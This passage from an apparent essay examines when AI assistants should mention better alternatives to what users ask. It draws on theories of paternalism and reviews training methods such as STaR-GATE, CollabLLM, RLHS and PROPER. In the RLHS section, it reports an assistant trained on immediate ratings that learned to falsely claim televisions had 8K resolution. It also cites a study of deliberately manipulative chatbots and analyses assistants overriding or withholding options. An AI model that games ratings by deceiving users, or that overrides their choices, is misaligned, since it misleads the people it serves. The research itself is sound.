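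If her liking then stays at 6, the sum still grows by 2 each week, although the assistant has stopped influencing her. A single discovery that she is permanently glad of could therefore use up the whole budget. Kanwal and Tran partly avoid this by modelling beliefs separately from preferences. Learning that the export exists changes her beliefs, so it may use none of the budget, while a campaign to make her love automation would use a lot of it. They also separate what a system does from how it presents information and frames options. That distinction is useful because the case for mentioning the export is much stronger than the case for any particular way of selling it.

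One objection to the budget is that it gives the developer more power over people's preferences. To enforce it, a company would have to estimate what each user wants, predict how different wordings would change that, and decide what she would have wanted otherwise. A company that could do this would also know how to sell her the nightly program. It would also choose the baseline and the size of the budget, since Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They allow that existing preferences shaped by addiction or discrimination may call for intervention, so the company would also have to judge when to intervene.

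Their best answer is that AI systems already influence preferences and that an explicit limit lets other people examine the choices behind it. It is convincing only if someone outside the company can inspect the limit or help set it. They also argue that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements. A companion that someone talks to every day might justify this much modelling, but an assistant that writes spreadsheet formulas probably doesn't. Rules about how it presents suggestions would need far less knowledge of the user.

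### Safeguards in the reply itself

The simplest rule is to do what the user asked before suggesting an alternative. The administrator then has her formula whether or not she likes the suggestion, and the assistant can't withhold the formula while it argues for the export. This order does anchor her on the formula, but the bias favours the option she picked herself. She may also stop reading once she has the formula, so the suggestion should be short and come straight after it.

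The assistant should also give its reasons and disclose any interest its developer has in her choice. The evidence on disclosure is mixed. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment barely worked, but fuller warnings worked better in Smith and colleagues' main experiment, in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface marked manipulative passages as they appeared, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot stood to gain. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw none.

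These warnings may have worked better than labels because they explained how the wording was influencing the reader, while a label identifies the product that someone is promoting. The experiments measured different things, so they are only loosely comparable. Every chatbot in the second experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how often such warnings would put people off honest advice. A company that profited from steering its users would also have little reason to add the warnings.

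The assistant should list only options that a sensible person in the user's position might choose. This rules out the PDF route and keeps the list short, since the administrator needs only the formula and the export unless she wants something that neither can do. The assistant should also give the same facts about each option, such as the setup time, the cost and the main drawback, which makes it harder to undersell the export.

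Refusing should take no effort. If she ignores the suggestion, her Monday should go on as before. The assistant shouldn't switch her to the export by default, ask her to justify refusing, or bring it up again every week. But being able to refuse easily protects her only from influence she notices. In the book experiment, readers could pick any title, yet most of those who talked to a persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored one.

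These rules work well for the administrator because the export is so much better for her that a fair description is enough. Ruth is harder to protect because her options are so close that even the order of two honest sentences could determine which one she picks. The assistant can tell her that an export would save about ten minutes a week, without mentioning the nightly program, which she doesn't want. If she then picks the worse option, she will lose little.

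## Paternalism and who decides what is better

Saying that Ruth might pick the worse option assumes that someone can tell which option is worse for her. The rule for mentioning an option relies on the same assumption, because it needs a figure for what the user gains, and people can disagree about what counts as a gain. An assistant that acts on its own view of what is good for a user risks paternalism.

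### When help becomes paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something if three conditions hold:

- It interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X does it without Y's consent.
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

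A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety is a standard example of paternalism. Threats and lies clearly count as interference, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to. Dworkin admits that other cases are hard to classify. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which also covers interfering with how someone makes a decision, even out of indifference to their values.

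Whether hiding an option is paternalistic also depends on the assistant's motive. An assistant acts paternalistically if it hides the free export because it predicts that learning a new command would stress the administrator. Hiding the export to sell her a nightly copying program also wrongs her, but it isn't paternalism.

Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Philosophers separately distinguish weak paternalism, which corrects only the means people choose for their own ends, from strong paternalism, which also overrides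 ends that seem mistaken. Joel Feinberg's version of the soft view allows others to inform a person and point out flaws in their reasoning, but requires them to respect the voluntary choice that follows.

Force is justified at the bridge only because nobody can explain the danger. An assistant can explain an export to the administrator in one sentence, so soft paternalism does not justify doing more than explaining it.

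### Where the five responses fall

An assistant that writes the formula and mentions the export doesn't limit the user's choices. Listing several options doesn't either, although their order may sway her. Asking where the list comes from is harmless if she can ignore the question. But if the assistant won't write the formula until she has compared her options, it forces her to make a decision she may not want to make. Sunstein (2017) argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and that making them do so can override their wishes.

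The assistant meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism if it runs the export instead of writing the formula, for the user's benefit and without her agreement. It also meets them if it refuses to write the formula so that she has to learn the export. Either might save her 90 hours a year, but Dworkin's definition doesn't settle whether that would justify the paternalism.

Doing only what she asked is harder to classify. If the assistant never thought of the export, its silence isn't paternalistic. If it thought of the export and left it out for her own good, whether that was paternalistic depends on whether she had a right to hear about it.

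Repeated urging lies in between. She can refuse each reminder, but after ten of them she has to work to get a plain formula. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, similarly grades how paternalistic software is when it helps people choose a retirement plan. Offering a menu need not be paternalistic at all, "Are you sure?" messages and extra clicks are moderately paternalistic, and forbidding every plan but one is highly paternalistic.

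Feinberg's view helps with an awkward result of the rule for replacing a request. If a user would follow up on a suggestion only one time in ten, the rule allows the assistant to override her request on a 2% chance of being right. If she missed the suggestion, the assistant should word it more clearly, but if she read it and ignored it, she has made a choice that, on Feinberg's view, the assistant should respect.

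### Four standards for "better"

A career shows how much harder these judgements can become. Suppose that Daniel, a hospital pharmacist aged 45, asks an assistant to improve his application to become head of his department. He mentions that he dreads meetings and that the best part of his week is training new staff. It hasn't occurred to him that he could teach pharmacy at a university. An assistant could judge what is better for him, or for the administrator, in at least four ways:

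| Standard | The administrator | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| What the person asked for | The formula | A stronger application |
| What the person would want if fully informed | The export, if the clinic allows it | Hard to say, since he has done neither job |
| What the person approves of in hindsight | Probably the export | Possibly whichever job he ends up in |
| What is good for the person, whatever they think | An accurate list and a shorter Monday | Depends on what makes a life go well |

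A person's request is the easiest standard to apply, and using it stops an assistant from inventing wishes for people. But the administrator chose only among the options she knew, so her request is weak evidence of whether she would want the export.

A standard of what is good for people, whatever they think, seems to give the assistant the most freedom only if that good leaves out deciding for oneself. The assistant could then conclude that Daniel belongs in a classroom. But Mill thought that a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode". If deciding for himself is part of what is good for Daniel, taking the decision away harms him even if he would enjoy teaching. The administrator loses less if someone else picks her spreadsheet method, since few people see a file format as part of who they are. Joan might still object, because she retypes her list to catch double bookings.

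### What a fully informed person would want

Full information is an easy requirement to meet for the administrator, because it takes only a minute to tell her what she needs to know about the export.

Daniel would need to know what it is like to run a department and what it is like to teach. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody may be able to hold all such knowledge at once. Some lives have to be lived to be understood, and part of what they are like comes from not knowing other lives. For a person raised in a closed religious community, for example, part of the experience is not knowing what the outside world offers. Someone who remembered several other lives couldn't have that experience.

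Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. Even if a person could absorb all this information, it might change them so much that their wishes would no longer carry authority for the person they used to be. A Daniel who remembered twenty years of management and twenty of teaching would in effect be much older than the man who asked for help, and might have stopped caring about things that matter to him now.

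Full information may also fail to produce a preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, enormous intelligence and knowledge of every published fact. He knows how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, and if there isn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. Similarly, Ruth might know everything about the formula and the export and still pick whichever came first.

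### What people approve of afterwards

People can come to approve of almost anything they end up with, which makes hindsight unreliable, even though it seems to avoid these problems by relying on a real person's verdict. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people adjust what they want to what they can get. The title comes from the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

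Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives an example of a preference that adjusts to a default. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it and has no interest in switching. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have preferred that one. Mary would approve of either plan, so the employer can't use her approval to choose between them.

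Adaptation also weakens the argument for leaving people alone. After ten years of retyping, the administrator may see two hours of typing as a normal part of Monday. If so, her contentment is no better evidence for the formula than Mary's is for her health plan.

Even so, hindsight works fairly well for the administrator, who can count the hours she saves. It works less well for Daniel, who will live only one of his two careers and may come to care about different things because of it. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. Her best-known example is having a first child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and it may change the values by which they would judge it. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like. An assistant could ask Daniel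 that question, which would be more honest than predicting that he will be happier as a teacher.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed a way to help people without replacing their values. They recommended changing how choices are presented while keeping every option available at nearly the same cost. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, or an employer can enrol staff in a pension that they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein call this approach libertarian paternalism and say it should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

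Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device. The driver picks the destination but leaves the route to the device because it has better information about the roads. He accepts that this is paternalism, but only about means. He separates three kinds of case. In many cases, people already have a clear goal, such as a woman who wants to lose weight and is glad when a restaurant starts listing calories. In others, people know they have a self-control problem and welcome help with it. The difficult cases are those like Mary's, where the nudge itself produces the preference.

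The administrator has a clear goal and lacks one fact, so mentioning the export gives them useful information, much as listing calories on a menu does, and leaves the choice to them. An assistant that ran the export without being asked would be making that choice for them.

Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how often people want help against their own choices. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that the question was very easy to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm had 2.7 million online users and a "panic button" that let them lock their own accounts. They did so about 3,000 times a week, or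 roughly once per 900 users, though some people with a gambling problem will not press the button. The dispute matters when a student who wishes to learn asks an assistant for finished answers. The assistant can hold back the answers with the student's consent if the student has stated that wish, but it should ask if it only suspects it.

### The hidden rational self

Infante and colleagues make a deeper objection to *Nudge*. When people's choices depend on how the options are presented, Thaler and Sunstein treat some of those choices as mistakes because the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to work out what the person would have chosen "preference purification". They argue that it relies on a model of each human being as a perfectly rational agent inside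 a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions, but psychologists have found no such agent.

Their examples show how little guidance an inconsistency gives. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low, whether $7.12 is too high, or whether there is a right figure.

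The economist Douglas Bernheim replies that we should discard only choices that rest on a factual mistake. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, discusses two of Bernheim's examples. In the easy one, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers that it holds bananas. It holds pears, and if she had looked inside both boxes, she would have picked the red one, which holds apples. Sugden agrees that correcting such a mistake may be unobjectionable.

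In the other example, Norma values an investment differently when she is told its final payout than when she is told its compound rate of return, although the two descriptions are equivalent. If she doesn't understand compound interest, Bernheim and his co-researchers treat the value she gives after hearing the payout as the correct one. Sugden objects that the descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that ordinary people don't value investments by working out a cash flow and then discounting it. His objection seems too strict, because someone who would be astonished by the sum she finally received has missed a fact, however she reasons.

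The administrator's case resembles that of the boxes. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that customers make a real mistake when energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices and they fail to find the cheapest. If the export produces the same list for less work, typing the list is the same kind of mistake. It isn't a mistake for Joan, because reading every name is part of what she wants and the export doesn't give her that. Daniel's two careers differ in almost every respect, so they can't be ranked by price as identical products can.

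Others have tried to keep the idea of correcting choices without assuming the hidden agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, uses structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they formed. *Banishing the Inner Econ and Justifying Paternalistic Nudges* gives up purified preferences because people construct their preferences when they choose, but it defends another standard for judging when someone chooses badly.

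Sunstein answers that people's judgements still limit what a designer may do, even when they don't pick out a single best design. If an employer rearranges its cafeteria and a customer ends up eating salad she dislikes, the nudge has failed. Where several designs would all leave people content, he thinks designers have to ask directly about people's welfare, or look at what informed people choose when they choose actively. Sugden doubts that approval after a nudge is stable. In one of Sunstein's cases, a doctor persuades a patient called Thomas to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Sugden points out that, just before surgery, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused.

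### Widening opportunity instead

Sugden proposes caring about how much people are able to choose instead of trying to work out what is best for them. He compares himself to a financial adviser with a 30-year-old client. The adviser can say that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether the client will spend it on a world cruise, social care or a home for stray dogs. On this view, more opportunity is in a person's interest even if their preferences are inconsistent, because it lets them pursue whatever turns out to matter to them.

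In one sense, telling the administrator about the export gives her no new opportunity, since the command was already in the menu. But Sugden also allows a regulator to make important clauses in insurance contracts stand out, because most customers would admit that they don't read the small print. Most users would probably also admit that they don't know every command in their software, and could welcome an assistant that pointed out the important ones. Few would say they can't be trusted to decide whether to use a command once they have heard of it, so an argument based on admitted weaknesses doesn't support running the export for them.

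For Daniel, widening opportunity means mentioning the university post and perhaps a way to try it, such as giving a few guest lectures, without ranking the two careers. This approach is attractive because the assistant knows little about what his life would be like in either. But it is less helpful in choosing which options to mention. Daniel could also become a diver or open a bakery, and a list of everything he might do would be useless to him. The assistant has to pick the few options it expects him to care about, which requires some view of his interests.

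*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it draws too little on psychology. In response to related criticism, Sugden says that a sense of being in control, like good health, is something people can weigh for themselves when they choose. He concedes that he said little about people who want to limit their own future options because they know they will be tempted.

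### AI choice engines

Sunstein has since applied his approach to AI. He defines a choice engine as a tool that takes some information about a person and their preferences and recommends one or more options. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. A language model can do the same. When he told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it suggested eight breeds, which he thought was an excellent answer.

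His main argument for choice engines is that people differ, so help that suits the average person can harm many others. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than those who struggle, who may only feel ashamed. Home energy reports save money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. In a study of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing one. An engine tailored to each user could help those who want help and leave the others alone. In the clinic, it would tell Maya about the export but learn not to push Joan to use it.

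Sunstein (2026) argues in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that bans and mandates look stronger when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. Measures that preserve choice often have the advantage when people differ, and leaving people alone makes sense when they differ, are well informed and are free of bias. Users who ask for tidying formulas differ from one another, and many don't know about exports, so by that reasoning the assistant should inform them and let them choose.

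A choice engine has one advantage over an assistant that volunteers an alternative, which is that people who consult it know they are making a choice and have asked for advice, while the administrator thought she had already chosen. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit people, and he wants legal safeguards against this.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI recommendation engines can respect autonomy and dignity while correcting for ignorance and bias. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the engines that work well are the dangerous ones. Someone has to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, and in practice the engine will. The essay also draws on Mill's view that judgement, like a muscle, grows only through use. A person who accepts good recommendations for ten years might still have every option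 but lose the ability to assess them. The essay cites research by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work and 17% worse on exams without it. This research is more about mathematics lessons than about knowing what one wants, so it supports the worry only indirectly.

Telling the administrator about an export gives her another option to compare and leaves the judgement to her. The charge of paternalism is much stronger in Daniel's case, because if he let an assistant choose his career, he would skip the thinking through which people work out what they care about.

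### The case for deference

The best reason for an assistant to do as people ask is that they know their own circumstances. Mill argued that outsiders rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong or may not fit the case. The administrator knows what her manager is like, who reads the list and what happened the last time the clinic changed its software. She may not think to mention any of this. An assistant that has read only one sentence about her Monday can't tell what it is missing.

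An assistant also repeats its mistakes, because it gives similar advice to everyone with a similar request. A colleague's bad advice about exports affects only one office. Under the earlier figures, the assistant could replace the formula with the export once it was 96% sure. If it did so for a million people and was right 96% of the time, 40,000 of them would face an untidy list on Monday with no formula. These failures would be concentrated among similar users, because a model that misunderstands Joan will tend to misunderstand everyone like her. The developer could correct the fault for all of them at once, but only if it knew about the fault.

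Being second-guessed is a burden in itself. People who would pay to avoid a warning label on a drink may believe the label but dislike what it implies about them, or simply want to enjoy the drink. Sunstein says that forced choices can impose a "hedonic or cognitive tax", meaning that they reduce people's pleasure or demand mental effort. A user who has to justify every request bears that burden each time.

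*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two arguments against paternalism, either of which could justify deferring to users. The practical argument is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The autonomy argument is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whatever the consequences. A more accurate assistant would weaken the practical argument but not the autonomy argument.

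The administrator's knowledge of the clinic and her right to decide for herself are strong reasons not to replace the formula, but much weaker reasons not to mention the export. She can use that knowledge to judge the export only if she has heard of it, and her right to decide means little if someone else has limited her options without telling her.

### The case for candour

People who favour candour argue that keeping quiet about a known better option also limits choice. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of doctors in 2015, in the case of Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk or discuss a caesarean, partly because she thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this wouldn't be in their interests. The baby was born with severe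 disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternative treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

The obstetrician's silence was paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, and it closed off an option as effectively as a refusal would have. But the same court ruled in 2023 that doctors don't have to discuss every conceivable treatment. They may use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement.

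Lawyers have a narrower duty to volunteer advice. The American Bar Association's commentary on its model rules says that a lawyer generally needn't advise until the client asks, but may have to speak up when the lawyer knows that the client's plan is likely to have serious legal consequences for the client. The commentary also says that lawyers ordinarily have no duty to give advice that a client has said is unwanted, and a user who writes "just the formula" is similar to such a client.

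Any duty of candour an assistant has is weaker than a doctor's, because it hasn't examined the clinic, the administrator asked for a formula rather than a consultation, and her Mondays are at stake rather than a child's health. But mentioning a better option in a sentence takes much less time than a medical consultation. A reasonable person in her position would think 90 hours a year significant, whereas someone asking for a synonym wouldn't think two minutes were. Daniel's remarks about meetings and training would make the university post material to him, even if it wouldn't be to most applicants.

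Failing to mention a better option also affects millions of users. In the earlier example, mentioning the export saved an average of 2.6 hours per user, even if only one in ten followed up the suggestion. If an assistant left it out for a million such users, they would lose 2.6 million hours in total, and hardly any of them would complain, because they wouldn't know what they had missed.

### Common ground and remaining disputes

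All these positions allow an assistant to write the formula and mention the export. Sunstein can defend mentioning it as information that serves a goal the administrator already has, and Sugden can defend it as help with a gap in her knowledge that she would readily admit. A defender of deference can accept it because the administrator still decides. Nobody in this debate argues for hiding the export from her, and running it without her agreement would be hard to justify.

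Sunstein and Sugden disagree about cases in which the facts don't settle what a person wants. For Ruth, whose choice depends on the order of two sentences, Sunstein would ask which option improves her welfare, while Sugden would say her adviser doesn't need to answer that question. They also disagree about mistakes that people don't admit to. Sunstein supports fuel-economy rules for cars because he thinks buyers neglect running costs. Sugden objects that this argument fails for citizens who don't believe they neglect those costs.

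Daniel's case raises both problems. The assistant can improve his application, mention that he might enjoy teaching at a university and suggest a guest lecture as an easy way to find out. He may answer that he still wants to run the department. Sunstein's approach could allow one more question about the meetings he dreads, in case he is giving too little weight to something he will mind for years. Under Sugden's approach, the assistant should go back to the application, because Daniel knows his options and has said which one he wants.

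## Training assistants to raise useful alternatives

Ordinary RLHF is a poor way to teach an assistant to help someone like Daniel, because raters judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding other things, such as how the rest of a conversation goes or how the user's decision turns out. Of the systems they have trained, only PROPER is designed to find what a user has missed, but the others address problems that any such training would face.

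### Crediting a question for what it leads to

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewards questions by how much the user's replies help, which a rater who sees only the question can't judge. It uses three language models. The Questioner, the model being trained, receives a request and asks questions about it. The Roleplayer answers as a person such as June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn. It works from a written description of that person, which the Questioner can't see. The Oracle sees both the description and the request, and writes an ideal answer.

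The Questioner held ten short conversations about each request, and the researchers scored each conversation by

$$\log p(g \mid t, s)$$

Here *t* is the request, *s* is the conversation, *g* is the Oracle's answer, and *p* is the probability that the original model would write that answer after reading the request and the conversation. A good question brings out facts that make the Oracle's answer easier to predict. The researchers kept the best conversation for each request, trained the Questioner on its own turns in that conversation, and repeated the process.

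The researchers used 25,500 combinations of a person and an everyday request. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 rated the trained model's final answers above the original model's in 72% of comparisons. When other models played the user, the best results were 65% and 62%. When trained on questions alone, the model lost its ability to answer and kept asking questions. The researchers fixed this by also training it on answers it had generated itself. When they used the Oracle's answers instead, the model began to make up facts about users, because those answers drew on information that had not come up in the conversation.

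In the administrator's case, the score depends on what the Oracle recommends. If it recommended an export, a question about where the list comes from would score well. But the Oracle's job is to carry out the request in a way that suits the person, so it would probably write her a formula.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea from questions to every kind of reply. To score a reply, they had a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns, repeated this three times and averaged the results. The score for each conversation is

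$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\min(\lambda N,\,1)+J$$

- *R*<sub>task</sub> is how well the final result matches a reference solution or passes a test.
- *N* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the user has to read and write.
- *λ* is the price of each token.
- *J* is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

Researchers trained a small language model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, on simulated conversations about writing, coding and mathematics. For comparison, they gave the original model written instructions to be proactive.

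| | Original model | Original with instructions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: overlap with the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Writing: interactivity out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The largest gain was in interactivity, which the reward included, so that gain mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. A study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant provides more useful evidence. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of".

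CollabLLM also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it responded to 53% of ambiguous questions with a question of its own, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

The reward gives the assistant little reason to mention an export. In the coding and mathematics tasks, each token reduced the reward by 0.0005, so a 40-token sentence about the export would reduce it by 0.02. If the reference solution is a formula, the sentence adds nothing to *R*<sub>task</sub>, so it can make up for that penalty only if the judge rates the response higher for including it.

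### Rating advice after the outcome

Two more turns of conversation still don't show whether the advice worked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model simulate what the user did next and how it turned out, and only then collected the rating. The developer gets a hindsight judgement without waiting for the real outcome.

With ordinary ratings, an assistant can get a high rating at the end of a conversation by making the user too optimistic. The method removes this incentive because a simulated outcome depends on what the user chose, not on how good the assistant made that choice sound. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as its predictions don't depend on the assistant's words.

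Their main experiment was a shop with three products in each category. The assistant could see each product's price and eight features, and the shopper had to ask about them. A simulated shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, talked to the assistant and then bought one product or none. A simulated rater compared pairs of these conversations, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training. Liang and colleagues scored the purchase as follows:

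- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $800 when a $600 television would have done scored 0.75.

With ordinary ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Rating after the outcome mostly prevented this. The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people:

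| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only the first rating would have seen no problem.

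The shopper's regret comes from a false claim, but the administrator's formula works exactly as the assistant promised. If she rates it after a month, she will still be satisfied, because she won't have seen how the month would have gone with the export. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of buying a suitable television would never have found out.

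A rater who compared two simulated months, one with the export and one without, would see the difference. The method already compares pairs of conversations, so it could be adapted to compare these months. But the simulated shopper could choose from only three products, and no reply could add a fourth. For the clinic, one of the replies would have to mention the export, and the simulated administrator would have to be able to act on it.

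### Finding what an answer leaves out

Kaur and colleagues built PROPER to look for those gaps directly. They call each relevant consideration a "dimension". For someone who wants code to sort a list, one dimension is whether the list contains duplicates. PROPER has four steps:

1. An ordinary assistant writes a baseline answer.
2. A model trained on successful conversations, with labels for the considerations they covered, suggests considerations that the user has not mentioned.
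3. A ranking formula selects a fixed number of them, *k*, along with any stated needs that the baseline answer missed.
4. Another model revises the baseline. Its instructions favour short additions over a rewrite and allow it at most one question.

At the clinic, the baseline would be the formula. The second step might identify the source of the list as a missing consideration, and the last step could turn that into a sentence about exports. The administrator would get the requested answer with that sentence added, which suits them better than a system that has to choose between answering and asking.

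The ranking selects the set *S* of *k* considerations that maximises

$$\sum_{d\in S}\log P(d\mid u)-\lambda_1\sum_{d\in S}\max_{e\in E}\text{sim}(d,e)-\lambda_2\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(d_i,d_j)$$

The first term favours considerations the model rates as likely to matter to this user, *u*. The middle term measures how close each consideration is to *E*, the needs that the user stated and the baseline missed. According to the paper's text, the ranking encourages this closeness, but the printed formula subtracts it. The last term subtracts points when the selected considerations resemble one another, which discourages repetition.

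The sign matters. The formula does not address the retyping that the administrator mentioned. Suppose *k* is 1, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is 2, and the model gives each of two candidates a probability of 0.3. Exporting the list has a similarity of 0.8 to the retyping problem, and backing up the spreadsheet has a similarity of 0.2.

| | Export | Backup | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | −1.20 − 1.60 = −2.80 | −1.20 − 0.40 = −1.60 | Backup |
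| Formula with a plus sign | −1.20 + 1.60 = 0.40 | −1.20 + 0.40 = −0.80 | Export |

The printed version would also penalise a missed need, because that need is identical to something in *E*. The minus sign is therefore probably a misprint. If the software also used the minus sign, PROPER got its scores with a ranking that penalised what users had said they needed.

Kaur and colleagues had GPT-5 score answers in three domains on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared PROPER, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with that model alone and with GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023. GPT-5 scored each comparison separately, so PROPER has two scores in each domain.

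| Domain | Llama alone | PROPER against Llama | GPT-4 | PROPER against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2.19 | 3.86 | 3.28 | 3.73 |
| Coding contests | 1.26 | 2.13 | 3.19 | 2.08 |
| Shopping | 2.34 | 4.06 | 3.46 | 4.11 |

PROPER helped most with medical questions and shopping, where people often leave out risks and preferences. In coding, GPT-4 won 69% of the comparisons. Contest problems include nearly everything that matters, and thinking of more considerations doesn't make a small model better at programming. With Qwen, another 8-billion-parameter model, PROPER came closer, scoring 2.97 to GPT-4's 3.11 but winning 56% of the individual tasks. The "gains of up to 84%" in the paper's summary are roughly the share of comparisons that PROPER won against the plain models, not a rise in score.

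Kaur and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Removing the model that suggests considerations lowered scores in every domain, while removing the ranking lowered them less. This is a good sign for the approach because it suggests that the gains depend on finding the right considerations and not only on rewriting the answer.

Their check on the ranking weights is less convincing. They report that lowering *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> consistently hurt medical and shopping answers. Medical scores did fall, from 4.00 to 3.70 with Llama, but Llama's shopping scores rose from 3.96 to 4.17. They present this test as evidence that PROPER's gains come from well-judged additions, not longer answers. But the weights affect which considerations the ranking selects, while *k* sets how many, so the test can't rule out that GPT-5 favored longer answers.

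An example from the PROPER paper illustrates that worry. A person with type 1 diabetes asked what was likely to happen if they caught the coronavirus. PROPER's answer explained the added risk and the effect on blood sugar, then recommended vaccination, hygiene and avoiding crowds. GPT-5 rated it highest, citing its "practical precautions". But the person hadn't asked how to avoid infection and had probably heard about hygiene already. The scoring guide favoured PROPER because it gave credit for covering gaps, which PROPER was built to do.

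Kaur and colleagues accept that a language model may reward certain styles and can't replace users' own satisfaction. They also tested 12 simulated conversations in each domain. PROPER won 32 of the 36, but this test again measured a preference for its answers, not what users did with them.

### Giving the user more control

An assistant might avoid guessing the user's goal altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that it should increase the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to control what happens around them. They tested the idea on people operating a simulated machine remotely. In its standard form, empowerment is

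$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;s')$$

where *a* is what the person does and *s'* is what happens later. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reveals about the result. If a person has *n* possible actions and each reliably leads to a different result, the value is log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Two such actions give one bit of empowerment and four give two.

This seems to favour telling the administrator about the export, but the command was already in her menu. If *a* covers everything she could do, telling her about it doesn't change her empowerment. For it to make a difference, a developer would have to count only the actions in her awareness set. Even then, the measure would depend on how many results she can bring about, not how good they are, so a pointless way of making a different list could score as well as the export.

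Having more options can also conflict with what someone wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that has fewer holiday choices after having a child, and warns that an assistant should not discourage them from having one. An assistant that maximised empowerment might likewise keep Daniel from committing to either career.

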